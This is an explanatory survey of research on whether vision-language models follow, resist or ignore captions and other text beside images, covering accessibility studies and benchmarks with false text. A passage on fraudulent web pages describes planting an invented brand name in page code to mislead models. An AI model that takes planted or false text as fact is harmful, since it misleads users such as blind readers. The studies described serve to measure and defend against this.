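# Whether vision-language models use or ignore the text supplied with an image

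## What it means to use, resist or ignore text beside an image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs for blind readers, answer questions about charts and read scanned documents. The images usually come with text. A news photograph has a caption, a product photograph sits on a shop's page, and someone who uploads a holiday picture to a chatbot usually adds a remark. That text can help the model, for instance by supplying a name that the image doesn't show. It can also mislead the model, for instance by stating the wrong colour. Researchers disagree about how far models rely on such text and how far they should, partly because the terms are unclear.

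### How an image and text reach the model

Most current models have three parts, as described in *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers. A projector, usually a much smaller network, converts those lists into the format in which a language model represents words. The converted lists are called image tokens. A token is the unit that a language model works on, which for text is a word or a piece of one. The language model then receives the image and text tokens in a single sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

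The model computes p(yₜ | P(E(V)), x), the probability of the next token yₜ. Here V is the image, E is the encoder, P is the projector, and x is all the text so far, which consists of the caption, the request and any part of the answer the model has already written. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) treats this as ordinary language modelling in which some of the tokens are visual. Training scores the model only on the text tokens, so it learns to use image tokens as input but not to produce them.

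Models differ in how much of the image reaches the language model. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, represents an image as 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026). Its successor allows a maximum of anywhere from 70 to 1,120 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). One version has no vision encoder and instead uses a single matrix multiplication to project raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token through a projector. It also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. A few models keep the image out of the token sequence. Among the eleven models that Vankadaru and DuTell (2026)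 compared in *Believing Is Seeing*, Llama-3.2-Vision has no image tokens in its main stream and uses separate cross-attention layers to draw on the image.

What lets a generated word depend on both sources is attention. An attention head is a small component of the model that moves information from one position in the input to another. Each layer runs many heads side by side, and each head computes its own weights for how much the other positions contribute. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, give the standard formula for one head:

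softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Q and K hold a query and a key for each position, and the products of queries and keys measure how well they match. The size of the vectors, d, is used to keep these products in range. The softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights to average the contents V. The mask M blocks attention to later positions. When the model generates a colour word, its heads can draw on both the image tokens and the caption tokens in the same step.

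The order of text and image matters in Gemma 3 because of its attention mask. Gu and colleagues explain that image tokens attend to one another in both directions but cannot attend to text that follows the image. A caption can therefore alter the image tokens only if it comes before the image. T5Gemma 2, a related model with a separate encoder for the whole prompt, has no such restriction. In both models, the generated words come last and have access to the whole prompt.

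A model can also access the image indirectly, because text tokens that follow the image absorb information from it, and later tokens can get the information from them. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this by cutting the attention from answer positions to image tokens in a 32-billion-parameter model. When the model answered counting questions immediately, this did not reduce accuracy, presumably because the question's tokens had already absorbed the necessary information. When the model reasoned step by step first, accuracy fell. Adding a text that listed every object with its colour eliminated the loss, but a similar list without the colours did not. Accompanying text can therefore stand in for the image when it contains the facts needed to answer the question, even if text and image agree perfectly.

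### Accompanying text and the instruction

Accompanying text is any text that comes with an image and gives information about it or its setting. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) lists the web page's address and title, its main text, the caption, and the alt text, which is a description in the page's code meant for screen readers. In one of the paper's examples, a caption identifies a half-submerged car as a Ford Explorer, not a Honda CRV. Photo files also carry metadata such as a date, place or file name.

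A user's remark is also text that a model can use, resist or ignore. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the facts), includes a photograph of soccer players. Two models correctly counted three players under a neutral prompt, but accepted a different answer when the user suggested one.

Unlike a claim such as "the umbrella is red", an instruction such as "describe this photograph" or "ignore the caption" cannot be true or false of a picture. A user's message often contains both, and the model receives both as text tokens in the same sequence. Some model families wrap the image in special marker tokens, as *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) describes, but in that paper's prompts only the written label "Caption:" set the caption apart from the surrounding text.

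In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) explicitly separated three elements of prompts for text-only models: a context ("The capital of France is London"), a question, and an intent, which is an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. They built pairs of prompts that differ in one of these elements. Li and colleagues applied the scheme to images, with intents such as "consider only the image". Separating the intent matters because whether a model is wrong to leave out a caption's contents depends on the instruction it was given.

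### Following, resisting and ignoring

In an invented example, a photograph shows three women on a bench, and the woman in the middle holds a green umbrella. The caption reads, "Ana Ruiz, Joan Pell and Mei Tan, left to right, at the reopening of the town library. Joan holds a red umbrella." The names and the occasion are right, but the colour is wrong. The request is "Describe this photograph." An image joined to text that supports a different answer is a conflict pair. Here, only the word "red" conflicts with the image.

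Suppose the model writes, "Ana Ruiz, Joan Pell and Mei Tan sit on a bench at the reopening of the town library. Joan Pell holds a red umbrella." This output follows the text, meaning that it adopts the text's content where the model would otherwise have written something else.

Suppose instead that the model writes: "Ana Ruiz, Joan Pell and Mei Tan sit on a bench at the reopening of the town library. Joan Pell holds a green umbrella." Here the model resists the caption, because it takes the text into account but reports the image where the two differ. It still follows the caption on the names, so following and resisting have to be judged separately for each detail.

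A model ignores the text beside an image if its output would have been the same whatever the text said. Given a captioned photo, such a model might write, "Three women sit on a bench. The one in the middle holds a green umbrella."

All three definitions depend on what a model would have done, which a single output cannot show. The last output could equally come from a model that resists the colour and leaves out the names because it does not treat them as part of a description. The first could come from a model that mistakes the green umbrella for a red one even without a caption, in which case the colour word did not come from the text. A test can address this by keeping the image and the request fixed, changing the text, and comparing the outputs.

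| Behaviour | Caption has "red" | Caption has "yellow" | No caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | names, red | names, yellow | no names, green |
| Resisting | names, green | names, green | no names, green |
| Ignoring | no names, green | no names, green | no names, green |

Resisting the caption and ignoring it lead to the same description of the umbrella. Only the names distinguish the two, so if the caption had contained only its sentence about the umbrella, the wording of the output might not have shown whether the model resisted the caption or ignored it.

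Some outputs leave out the details that would show whether the model used the text, such as "Three women sit close together on a bench, smiling." This description gives no colour or names, so it is compatible with every row of the table. If the model had mentioned the umbrella, it might have written "red" or "green". The caption may even have caused the omission. If the model mentions the umbrella once someone corrects the caption to "green", then the conflict led it to leave the umbrella out, and it did not ignore the text.

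Text can also change a model's output when it doesn't conflict with the image. For *BLUEX Revisited* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe images from exam papers, once from the image alone and once with the exam question beside it. The descriptions written with the question tended to be much shorter, probably because the model concentrated on what the question needed. The model used the text, even though there was no false claim to follow or resist. Showing that a model ignores text therefore requires ruling out this kind of influence as well as the adoption of particular facts.

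Models also choose words by probability, so the same prompt can yield different outputs and two different prompts can yield the same one. A finer comparison looks at the probabilities themselves. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, who worked with text-only models, define the persuasion score of a context c for a question q as

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

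where the sum runs over all possible answers a, and p(a | q) is the answer's probability averaged over the contexts that might have stood there. Say that across many captions a model gives "green" a probability of 0.9 and "red" 0.1, and that the caption with the red umbrella shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The score is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The likeliest answer is "green" in both cases, and a reader who saw only that answer would conclude that the caption had done nothing.

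A score of zero means that one particular text did not change the probabilities. Du and colleagues call the average score over all contexts susceptibility. A susceptibility of zero means that the model ignores text in the strict sense, because no text would change the probabilities. Nobody can test every text, so how much a few unchanged outputs can establish is partly a statistical question. It also depends on which texts are tested. In Du and colleagues' experiments with open-ended questions, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts that did not, for at least 95% of the topics. A caption about the umbrella in a question may therefore change a model's answer even if a caption about the weather does not.

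The same comparison works on the image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked the picture and checked whether the model's output probabilities changed. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases across nine models, the blank image registered and changed the probabilities, but the model still made up an answer about the image's contents. This check is useful for the bench photograph when the output follows the caption, because a model could produce nearly all of that output by copying the caption without using the picture.

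### Prior knowledge as a third source

A model can also answer from prior knowledge, which it learned in training, rather than from the image or the text. With both the photograph and the caption removed, a model asked for the colour of a woman's umbrella might well answer "black", because black umbrellas are common. If "black" turns up in a description of the bench photograph, neither the photograph nor the caption supplied it. If the caption contains "black", it is harder to tell whether the word came from the caption or from prior knowledge. If the model still answers "black" after the caption is removed, the caption did not produce that answer.

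Vankadaru and DuTell measured prior knowledge by removing the image. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model's training favours a parrot. They counted an item as a conflict only if the model preferred the expected answer without the image, which left between 391 and 425 of 500 items, depending on the model. With the image restored, the models preferred the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of these conflicts. Ten of the eleven models followed the image more often when it was clearer and when the prior was weaker. Together, those two factors accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so they poorly predict the result for any single picture.

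A model's prior knowledge also affects how much accompanying text changes its answers. In one of the models that Du and colleagues studied, added text changed answers about entities common in the training data less than answers about obscure ones. A caption that misnames a famous person is therefore a different test from one that misnames Joan Pell, about whom the model has no prior knowledge.

Three sources can conflict in three pairs: image against text, image against prior, and text against prior. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, built test items that each contain exactly one of these conflicts, and collected more than 7,500 written-out chains of reasoning from three models. They distinguish a conflict that exists in the input from one that becomes active while the model reasons. Depending on the model, 78% to 90%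 of the chains showed an active conflict. In the rest, the input contained a contradiction, but the automated annotation detected no sign of it in the reasoning. Similarly, a model describing the bench could pass over the umbrella without the conflict between the two colours ever becoming active.

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it has processed the text. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. If a probe can recover the caption's "red" from those numbers, that information reached the point in the network where the probe was applied. Hua and colleagues trained a probe to tell image tokens from caption tokens, and it did so without error. They also trained it on shuffled labels to check that the classifier had not simply learned the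 task by itself. Even a sound probe shows only that a fact is present. If "red" can be read from the activations of a model whose description stays the same under every caption, the model has processed the text but still ignored it in the sense defined here.

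## The view that a description should draw on the accompanying text

Whether ignoring a caption is a fault depends on what the description is for. In the invented example, "Three women sit on a bench" is true of the photograph, but a blind reader who finds the picture on the town's news page probably wants to know who attended the reopening of the library. The caption gives the names, so a description that leaves them out is poor even if everything in it is correct.

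The same image can also need different descriptions in different contexts. Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *ContextRef*, give the example of a sculpture in a park. In an encyclopedia article about sculptures, the description should focus on the sculpture, but in an article about photographic composition it may need to mention the sculpture only briefly. A model that ignores the article has no basis for choosing which description to write. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel cite similar evidence from Stangl and colleagues, who studied what blind and low-vision people want to know about images. For a photograph of a bazaar, people wanted to hear about the bazaar if the photograph came with a news story, and about the shirts on sale if it came from an online shop.

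The accompanying text can help a model choose which visible details to describe, such as the sculpture or the shirts. It can also supply facts that the image does not show, such as the women's names. Using the text for such facts is riskier, because they may be false.

### Captions as material for descriptions

Some of the evidence for this view comes from *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 96,918 Wikipedia images, each with a caption, a description in the alt text and a nearby paragraph of the article. One photograph in the article on bananas has the description "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas", which can replace the photograph. Its caption assumes that the reader can see the photograph, and identifies Cavendish bananas as the main commercial variety on the world market.

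Captions and descriptions also differ in wording. Proper nouns make up more than 26% of captions and more than 15% of descriptions. Descriptions contain more adjectives and common nouns, in phrases such as "white shirt" and "dark hair". Still, the caption and description of the same image resembled each other more than randomly paired ones did, so captions hold some of the information that belongs in a description. Captions are also far more common. Kreiss and colleagues estimated from a sample of 10,000 articles that about 91% of Wikipedia's images have a caption and only 6% have alt text.

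A caption is a poor substitute for a description, however, so the view that a model should draw on the text does not justify copying it. In the same study, 277 people rated texts for a sample of 300 images. They found the descriptions more useful for imagining a picture, but learned more from the captions about things the picture did not show. The raters in *ContextRef* likewise judged descriptions less useful when they merely duplicated the caption.

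Kreiss and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without accompanying text to find out whether it helps them write descriptions. They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated text matches the wording of a human one and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. One model scored 0.21 from the image alone, 0.23 with the article paragraph added and 0.28 with the caption added. A paragraph from a different image's article gave 0.19, so the gain came from the content of the text and not from the extra words in the input. The paragraph helped more when the task was to write captions, raising the score from 0.10 to 0.15.

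These scores measure how closely the descriptions resemble what Wikipedia's editors wrote. The editors knew the article and could often see the caption, so a model given the same material would probably sound more like them. The experiment doesn't show that the descriptions became more accurate, or that blind readers found them more useful.

Two years later, Chung and Yu (2023), in *VLIS*, used the same images to compare a vision-language model called BLIP-2 with a method that gave a text-only language model more control. Their method chooses each next word x by the score

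p_text(x)^(1/τ) · p_vl(x | image) / p_vl(x)

where p_text is the text-only model's probability for the word and p_vl is the vision-language model's. Both also depend on the text so far. The number τ, called a temperature, adjusts how strongly the text-only model's preferences count. The fraction is large when the image makes a word more likely than it would otherwise be. To estimate the denominator, Chung and Yu showed BLIP-2 a plain black and a plain white image and averaged the two probabilities. The text-only model thus does most of the writing, and the vision-language model steers it towards words that fit the picture.

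Each system wrote one text per image, and Chung and Yu scored it against both the Wikipedia caption and the Wikipedia description, using CIDEr multiplied by 100. BLIP-2 scored 20.0 against the captions and 30.6 against the descriptions, so it wrote in the style of a description. The combined method scored 44.1 against the captions and 28.3 against the descriptions, so its text was much closer to the captions, which reflect the article, and almost as close to the descriptions. Some of this gain may not come from the article. Chung and Yu also found that BLIP-2 tended to leave out names even when it could supply them, and a text-only model would correct that with or without an article. The result is mainly of historical interest now, because BLIP-2 is much weaker than current models at following text in a prompt.

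### Web pages and blind readers

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel tested the idea with the people it is meant to help. They built a browser extension that describes an image on request, using OpenAI's GPT-4V and the web page around the image. At first they gave the model the page's text or code directly, but it relied on this so heavily that it tended to repeat or summarise the page instead of describing the image. For a news photograph, for example, it summarised the article.

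The extension filters the text in several steps. It first gives each passage on the page a relevance score based on its distance from the image (weighted 0.55), how well its content matches the image (0.35) and whether it sits beside the image or above or below it (0.1). CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, measures how well the content matches. GPT-4V then picks out the words that correspond to something visible, so it might link "Rose Garden" to flowers in the background. A further step removes anything that GPT-4V cannot find in the image. GPT-4V then writes the description, with placeholders for people's names that it fills in at the end.

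Twelve blind and low-vision people, all regular users of AI description tools, compared the results with descriptions that GPT-4V had written from the image alone. For six images chosen by the researchers, the participants rated both versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| Average rating | Image alone | Image and page |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.48 | 4.13 |
| Ease of imagining the picture | 3.33 | 4.08 |
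| Relevance | 3.79 | 4.09 |
| Plausibility | 3.27 | 3.75 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and 76% of the time participants preferred the version that used the page. When they chose the images themselves, they preferred it for 16 of the 24 and the other version for 5. This time they knew which version was which, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

Participants' comments suggest that the text was useful both for choosing what to describe and for naming it specifically. On a page selling a sofa, ten of the twelve participants preferred a description that focused on the sofa to one that covered the whole room. The other two liked hearing about the room because it helped them judge how the sofa would go with other furniture. Participants also appreciated people's names and specific terms, such as "Himalayas" instead of "mountain range". GPT-4V normally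 declines to identify people from a photograph, so the page was often the only source of a name.

Terms taken from the page did not always help. Two participants did not know what a Grammy trophy looks like and wanted the plainer "gramophone trophies" as well. For a news photograph of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the description that used the page named them but left out that they were walking side by side, which the other description included. One participant wanted the two combined.

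Before the trial, two researchers checked 708 sentences from descriptions of 24 images for errors. The share of accurate sentences was similar with and without the page, and they found no case of the model naming the wrong person. Most of the errors that came from the page involved interpretation. For example, one image showed the singer Billie Eilish with her awards, in a social media post about her change of brand. The description said the gleam of the awards symbolised "a brand transformation and her rise as a global phenomenon", which comes from the post and is not visible in the picture.

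This is good evidence that filtered text improves descriptions for this group of readers, but weaker evidence that borrowing from the text is safe. The study used ordinary pages and did not plant false details to test whether the descriptions would repeat them, and 24 images are too few to catch rare mistakes. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel expect that descriptions could get names wrong in group photographs when the text contains many names.

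Text can help even when it contains no facts about the image. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, used photographs that blind people had taken and the questions they had asked about them. For each of 92 test photographs, the researchers found the four most similar photographs among 491 others and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions that went with those four. They presented these questions as a guide to what users care about and instructed the model to disregard them if they conflicted with the image. They did not give the model the question asked about the test photograph itself.

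The guided descriptions answered that hidden question for 70 of the 92 photographs, compared with 58 for descriptions written without the guidance. The evaluators preferred the guided version in 54.3% of cases and the unguided one in 20.7%, and had no preference in the rest. For a photograph of a food product whose owner wanted to know how much sodium it contained, the guided description mentioned that no nutritional information was visible. The evaluators were researchers, not blind users, and they judged the descriptions largely by whether they answered the question. Even so, the experiment isolates the first use of text, because the old questions contained no answers for the model to copy and could only affect which details it looked for and reported.

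### Images that cannot be understood without the text

In the cases so far, a model that ignored the text could still write something true, but some questions cannbe answered from the image alone. A photograph of a staircase may not show whether the photographer was going up or down, but the answer becomes clear if the photographer mentions whether the plants were above or below. *CODIS* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 216 such images. Each question is asked twice about the same image, with different accompanying texts that call for different answers. One item asks which way the animal faces in a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. The answer is left if the text identifies the animal as a duck and right if it identifies it as a rabbit.

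A model that ignored the text and always answered "left" would get half of these questions right but never both questions in a pair. Luo and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the share of pairs with two correct answers. They also counted how often the two texts led to answers with different meanings. The table gives percentages for humans and six of the 14 models, all of which date from around 2023.

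| | Single questions correct | Both in a pair correct | Answers differ between the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87.7 | 86.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4V | 56.9 | 32.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini | 52.7 | 26.1 | 43.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-2-7B | 44.1 | 11.9 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.5 | 9.1 | 19.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 44.2 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| BLIP-2-6.7B | 46.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

BLIP-2 answered nearly half of the individual questions correctly but gave equivalent answers to both texts in more than 93% of pairs. Judging by its answers, it ignored the difference between the texts in those pairs. Models often defaulted to one answer instead. For example, among questions where "up" and "down" were each correct 15 times, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "up" 21 times and "down" 8 times.

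GPT-4V's failures had more than one cause. Its answers differed in 54.7% of pairs, but both were correct in only 32.3%. In the remaining 22.4%, the text changed the answer but at least one of the two was still wrong. GPT-4V also had trouble reading the images. When Luo and colleagues replaced 96 of them with detailed written descriptions, its score on pairs rose from 35.1% to 51.0%. A low score on this test therefore does not by itself show that a model ignored the text, and whether its two answers differ is better evidence of that.

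These results are old for this field, and the leaderboard on the *CODIS* project page lists only the original 14 models. One newer test on the same principle, *MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025), has 1,278 items in Chinese, English and Malay. In most of them, the text is ambiguous and the image settles its meaning. In 372, both are ambiguous and only the combination has a single reading. The 19 models tested, all from generations up to early 2025, remained well behind humans overall.

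The most recent results come from *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adds sound. Each of its 327 questions requires a text, an image and an audio clip, and the questions come in groups that share a scene but vary one of the inputs. The best of 14 systems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.4% of single questions correctly, close to the 95.1% for humans. It got every question right in 71.2% of groups, compared with 91.6% for humans. Its group score fell to 16.4% without the text, 57.2% without the image and 51.8% without the audio.

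These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the groups are larger and usually vary the image or the audio instead of the text. But a model whose score falls sharply without the text is clearly using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro may rely on the text too much. With the text alone, it got 42.6% of groups right, compared with 18.2% for humans, although Kang and colleagues designed the questions so that one or two inputs would not be enough to determine the answer. They attribute such scores to prior knowledge and shortcuts. The multiple-choice format also helped a great deal. When the systems had to answer in their own words, as they do when they write a description, Gemini 3.1 Pro's group score was 4.6%, compared with 79.2% for humans.

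### Seen details and borrowed details

The main objection to drawing on the text is that a reader who cannot see the image cannot tell which details came from the image and which from the text. If a description of the bench photograph wrongly mentions a red umbrella taken from the page, a sighted reader can check the picture, but a blind reader has only the description and the page, which agree. One participant in Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's trial trusted the description more because some of its details also appeared on the web page. That agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the model did not copy the details from the page.

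The plausibility ratings rose when the model used the page, but the participants could not check the descriptions against the images, so a convincing error would have raised the ratings too. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel acknowledge that errors borrowed from a page may be more believable than others. In the *ContextRef* study, sighted people rated each description before and after they saw the image, and Kreiss and colleagues note that only the second rating could reflect whether the description was true. Earlier work by MacLeod and colleagues, cited in *CANVAS* (2026), found that blind users place too much trust in captions phrased with certainty.

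The objection has much less force against the first use of text. A model that describes the sofa and skips the curtains has used the page without taking any facts from it. The objection also doesn't justify leaving out everything the image cannot confirm. Sighted readers also take the women's names on trust, since nothing in the photograph shows that the middle one is Joan Pell, but they know that the name came from the caption.

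A description can give blind readers the same advantage by stating where a detail came from. For the bench photograph, a model could write: "Three women sit on a bench. The caption names them, from left to right, as Ana Ruiz, Joan Pell and Mei Tan. The woman in the middle holds a green umbrella, which the caption calls red." This keeps the names, reports the colour correctly and warns the reader that the caption contains at least one mistake. A false caption may still help a model describe the rest of the scene more completely, so one wrong word is not a reason to discard the whole text.

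Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's extension offers a simpler version of this. It shows the description based on the page next to one based on the image alone, partly so that users can spot errors by comparing them. If one mentions a red umbrella and the other a green one, the reader at least knows that something is wrong. But the labels apply to whole descriptions rather than single details, and the reader has to read both. Participants in the trial rarely opened even the longer version of a single description. Naming the source within the sentence takes fewer words, and a model could do so only for details that the image does not confirm.

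None of these studies tested whether such wording makes readers trust details taken from the text less, or whether readers would find it tiresome. The wording also requires the model to track which input each detail came from. If a model takes "red" from the caption and presents it as visible in the photograph, the attribution makes the error harder to catch because it gives the reader a specific reason to believe it.

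## The view that models trust text too much

When a model takes "red" from a caption and reports it as visible in the photograph, it is relying on the caption over the photograph. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, argued that vision-language models do this so often that they have "blind faith in text". The researchers tested short answers to questions rather than open descriptions, which made it easier to trace each answer to the text or the image.

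### Matching, corrupted and irrelevant text

Deng and colleagues gave ten models 5,500 questions: 1,000 about everyday photographs (from the VQAv2 dataset), 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 mathematics problems with figures, and 2,500 about which brand a web page belonged to. They asked each question with each of three kinds of text. Matching text supported the correct answer, corrupted text supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text came from random Wikipedia articles. For a question about which green vegetable is on a pizza, the matching text mentions slices of green pepper and the corrupted text mentions broccoli. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might be irrelevant, incomplete or wrong.

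To measure reliance on text, the researchers first recorded each model's answer from the image alone and its answer from the text alone. They kept only the questions on which the two differed. They then gave the model both sources and calculated

text preference ratio = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

where p_text is the share of the new answers that match the text-only answer, and p_image is the share that match the image-only answer. If 30 answers out of 100 match the text, 50 match the image and 20 match neither, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The table gives percentages for seven of the ten models on the everyday photographs.

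| Model | Accuracy, no text | Accuracy, corrupted text | Ratio, corrupted text | Ratio, matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88 | 68.17 | 9.58 | 49.86 |
| GPT-4o | 78.39 | 70.75 | 27.09 | 69.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51 | 50.79 | 29.22 | 13.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82 | 51.55 | 52.42 | 89.15 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.33 | 49.29 | 59.40 | 88.32 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96 | 42.87 | 67.56 | 79.10 |
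| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45 | 28.69 | 85.52 | 86.25 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B could answer most of the questions from the photograph, but one false sentence usually changed its answer. False text changed the answers of the two large proprietary models, Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, much less often than those of the open models and the smaller proprietary ones. Irrelevant passages did little harm on this task, and no model's ratio for them reached 14%.

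The results for documents were similar. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 10.0% with corrupted text, and Claude Sonnet's only from 87.0% to 84.6%.

The web pages are a security risk because a fraudulent site can put anything in its code. Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand name into the code and showed it to the models with a screenshot of the page. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's did not fall. This test is less clean than the others, because in the example the paper prints, the real brand, Adobe, is still in the code below the invented one, so the text also supports the right answer. Irrelevant text also did far more damage here. When random Wikipedia sentences replaced the code, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 16.3%.

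### What the ratio leaves out

The text preference ratio can make a model look more robust than it is. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio with corrupted text is close to GPT-4o's, but the text lowered its accuracy by 35 points and GPT-4o's by only 8. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, which probably explains the difference. If half of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers matched the image, a ratio of 29% would mean that about 21% matched the text and the remaining 29% matched neither.

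Some of those answers may be new mistakes caused by the conflict. Others may restate the text's claim in different words, since Deng and colleagues counted only exact matches. Either way, they differ from the model's answers when it had only the image, so the text changed them. A low ratio is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored the text.

A single ratio also doesn't show whether a model can tell good text from bad. Claude Sonnet followed the text in half of the conflicts when the text was right and in a tenth when it was wrong. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed it about 86% of the time in both cases, which fits the phrase "blind faith" much better. Matching text raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 85.5% to 92.8%, even though the model appears to follow false text more often than true text. Its ratio therefore probably leaves out many answers that the text improved.

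### Wording, relevance, size and order

Asking models to focus on the image had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B had an average ratio of 16.8% when asked to focus on the text and 14.2% when asked to focus on the image. The relevance of the text mattered more. Deng and colleagues used a keyword search to find passages that resembled the question but had nothing to do with the image. Models took an answer from the passage more often when it resembled the question more closely.

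Larger models did somewhat better. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio with corrupted text fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 74% at 13 billion and 68% at 34 billion. The gap between the ratios for matching and corrupted text grew from almost nothing at 7 billion to 12 points at 13 billion, but did not grow further at 34 billion.

Models also tended to follow whichever source, text or image, produced the more confident answer on its own. Deng and colleagues measured confidence as the length-adjusted probability a model assigned to its own answer. Favoring the more confident answer is reasonable in itself, and it may explain part of the bias toward text, because a model can be confident more easily about a sentence that states the answer than about a small or blurred object in a photograph.

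One finding, about the order of text and image, turned out to depend on how the rest of the prompt was arranged. Deng and colleagues reported that Phi-3.5 followed the text more when it came before the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the original prompt, where moving the image after the false text cut accuracy from 42.6% to 28.9%. But the instructions and the warning in that prompt moved with the text. The researchers then removed the warning, put an instruction to answer from the image at the start and the question at the end, and swapped only the image and the text. With this prompt, putting the image last raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 14.9% to 32.6%. When they restored the original wording and warning but kept both before the image and the text, putting the image last still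 raised agreement with it by 9.5 points.

Their main experiment used three models and two sets of 240 photographs. Putting the image after the text raised accuracy by 12 to 28 percentage points when the text was false, and made little difference when the text was unrelated. But false text lowered accuracy a lot in either order. On one set, Pixtral-12B chose the right one of two answers 91.5% of the time from the image alone. With false text, it did so 23.5% of the time when the image came first and 35.6% when it came last, although the prompt told it to answer according to the image. Deng and colleagues were right that the models relied on text, although the order effect they reported was misleading.

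### Text that favours one wrong answer

Deng's corrupted text always supported a particular wrong answer. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether that support is what makes false text harmful. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from four datasets and changed only the accompanying text, again with a warning that it might be inaccurate. The table illustrates each kind of text with an item that shows boys building something in the sand on a beach. The answer options are building castles, tunnelling, fighting and eating. The accuracy figures, in percent, come from a dataset of school science questions.

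| Accompanying text | On the beach | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.3 | 89.9 |
| True, helps answer the question | building in the sand | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| True, about something else | clouds and seabirds | 80.5 | 89.2 |
| Unrelated | an encyclopedia passage | 81.5 | 90.1 |
| False, fits no option | flying a kite | 80.3 | 89.8 |
| False, fits a wrong option | wrestling and shoving | 37.3 | 35.9 |

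Le and colleagues call the effect in the last row option-redirecting bias. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong option that the text suggested on 59% of the science questions. Across the 24 combinations of model and dataset, text suggesting a wrong option lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 54.0 points compared with no text.

The text that redirected answers was false, despite the paper's title. It was "helpful" only in that it addressed the question. True text about another part of the scene changed accuracy by at most 2 points in any combination, as did false text that matched none of the options.

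The study is good evidence that a plausible false answer to the question can override the image, but the second of these results only weakly supports the claim that models can disregard other false statements. A model misled by the text about boys flying a kite could not give that answer, because it was not among the options, so the model had to use the image or guess. In an open description, it could have written that the boys were flying a kite. The false texts also differed in length. On the science questions, those that favoured a wrong option averaged 53 tokens, while the others averaged 6.

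### Worked examples in the prompt

Text in a prompt can also belong to other images. A user might show a model several captioned photographs and then ask it to caption a new one in the same style. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested whether models learn from the pictures in such examples or only from the captions. For each new photograph, the researchers added visually similar ones to the prompt, with captions written by people. They tested seven models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, all now old.

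They then replaced the example photographs with plain black images. Most of the models wrote captions of about the same quality as before, and two versions of InstructBLIP did better on two of the three datasets. When they removed the example images altogether, the LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP improved. Idefics2 did much worse, but only in the version without instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to carry out requests. The black images had not caused a similar drop, so the cause was probably the loss of the familiar alternation of image and text, not the loss of the photographs' contents.

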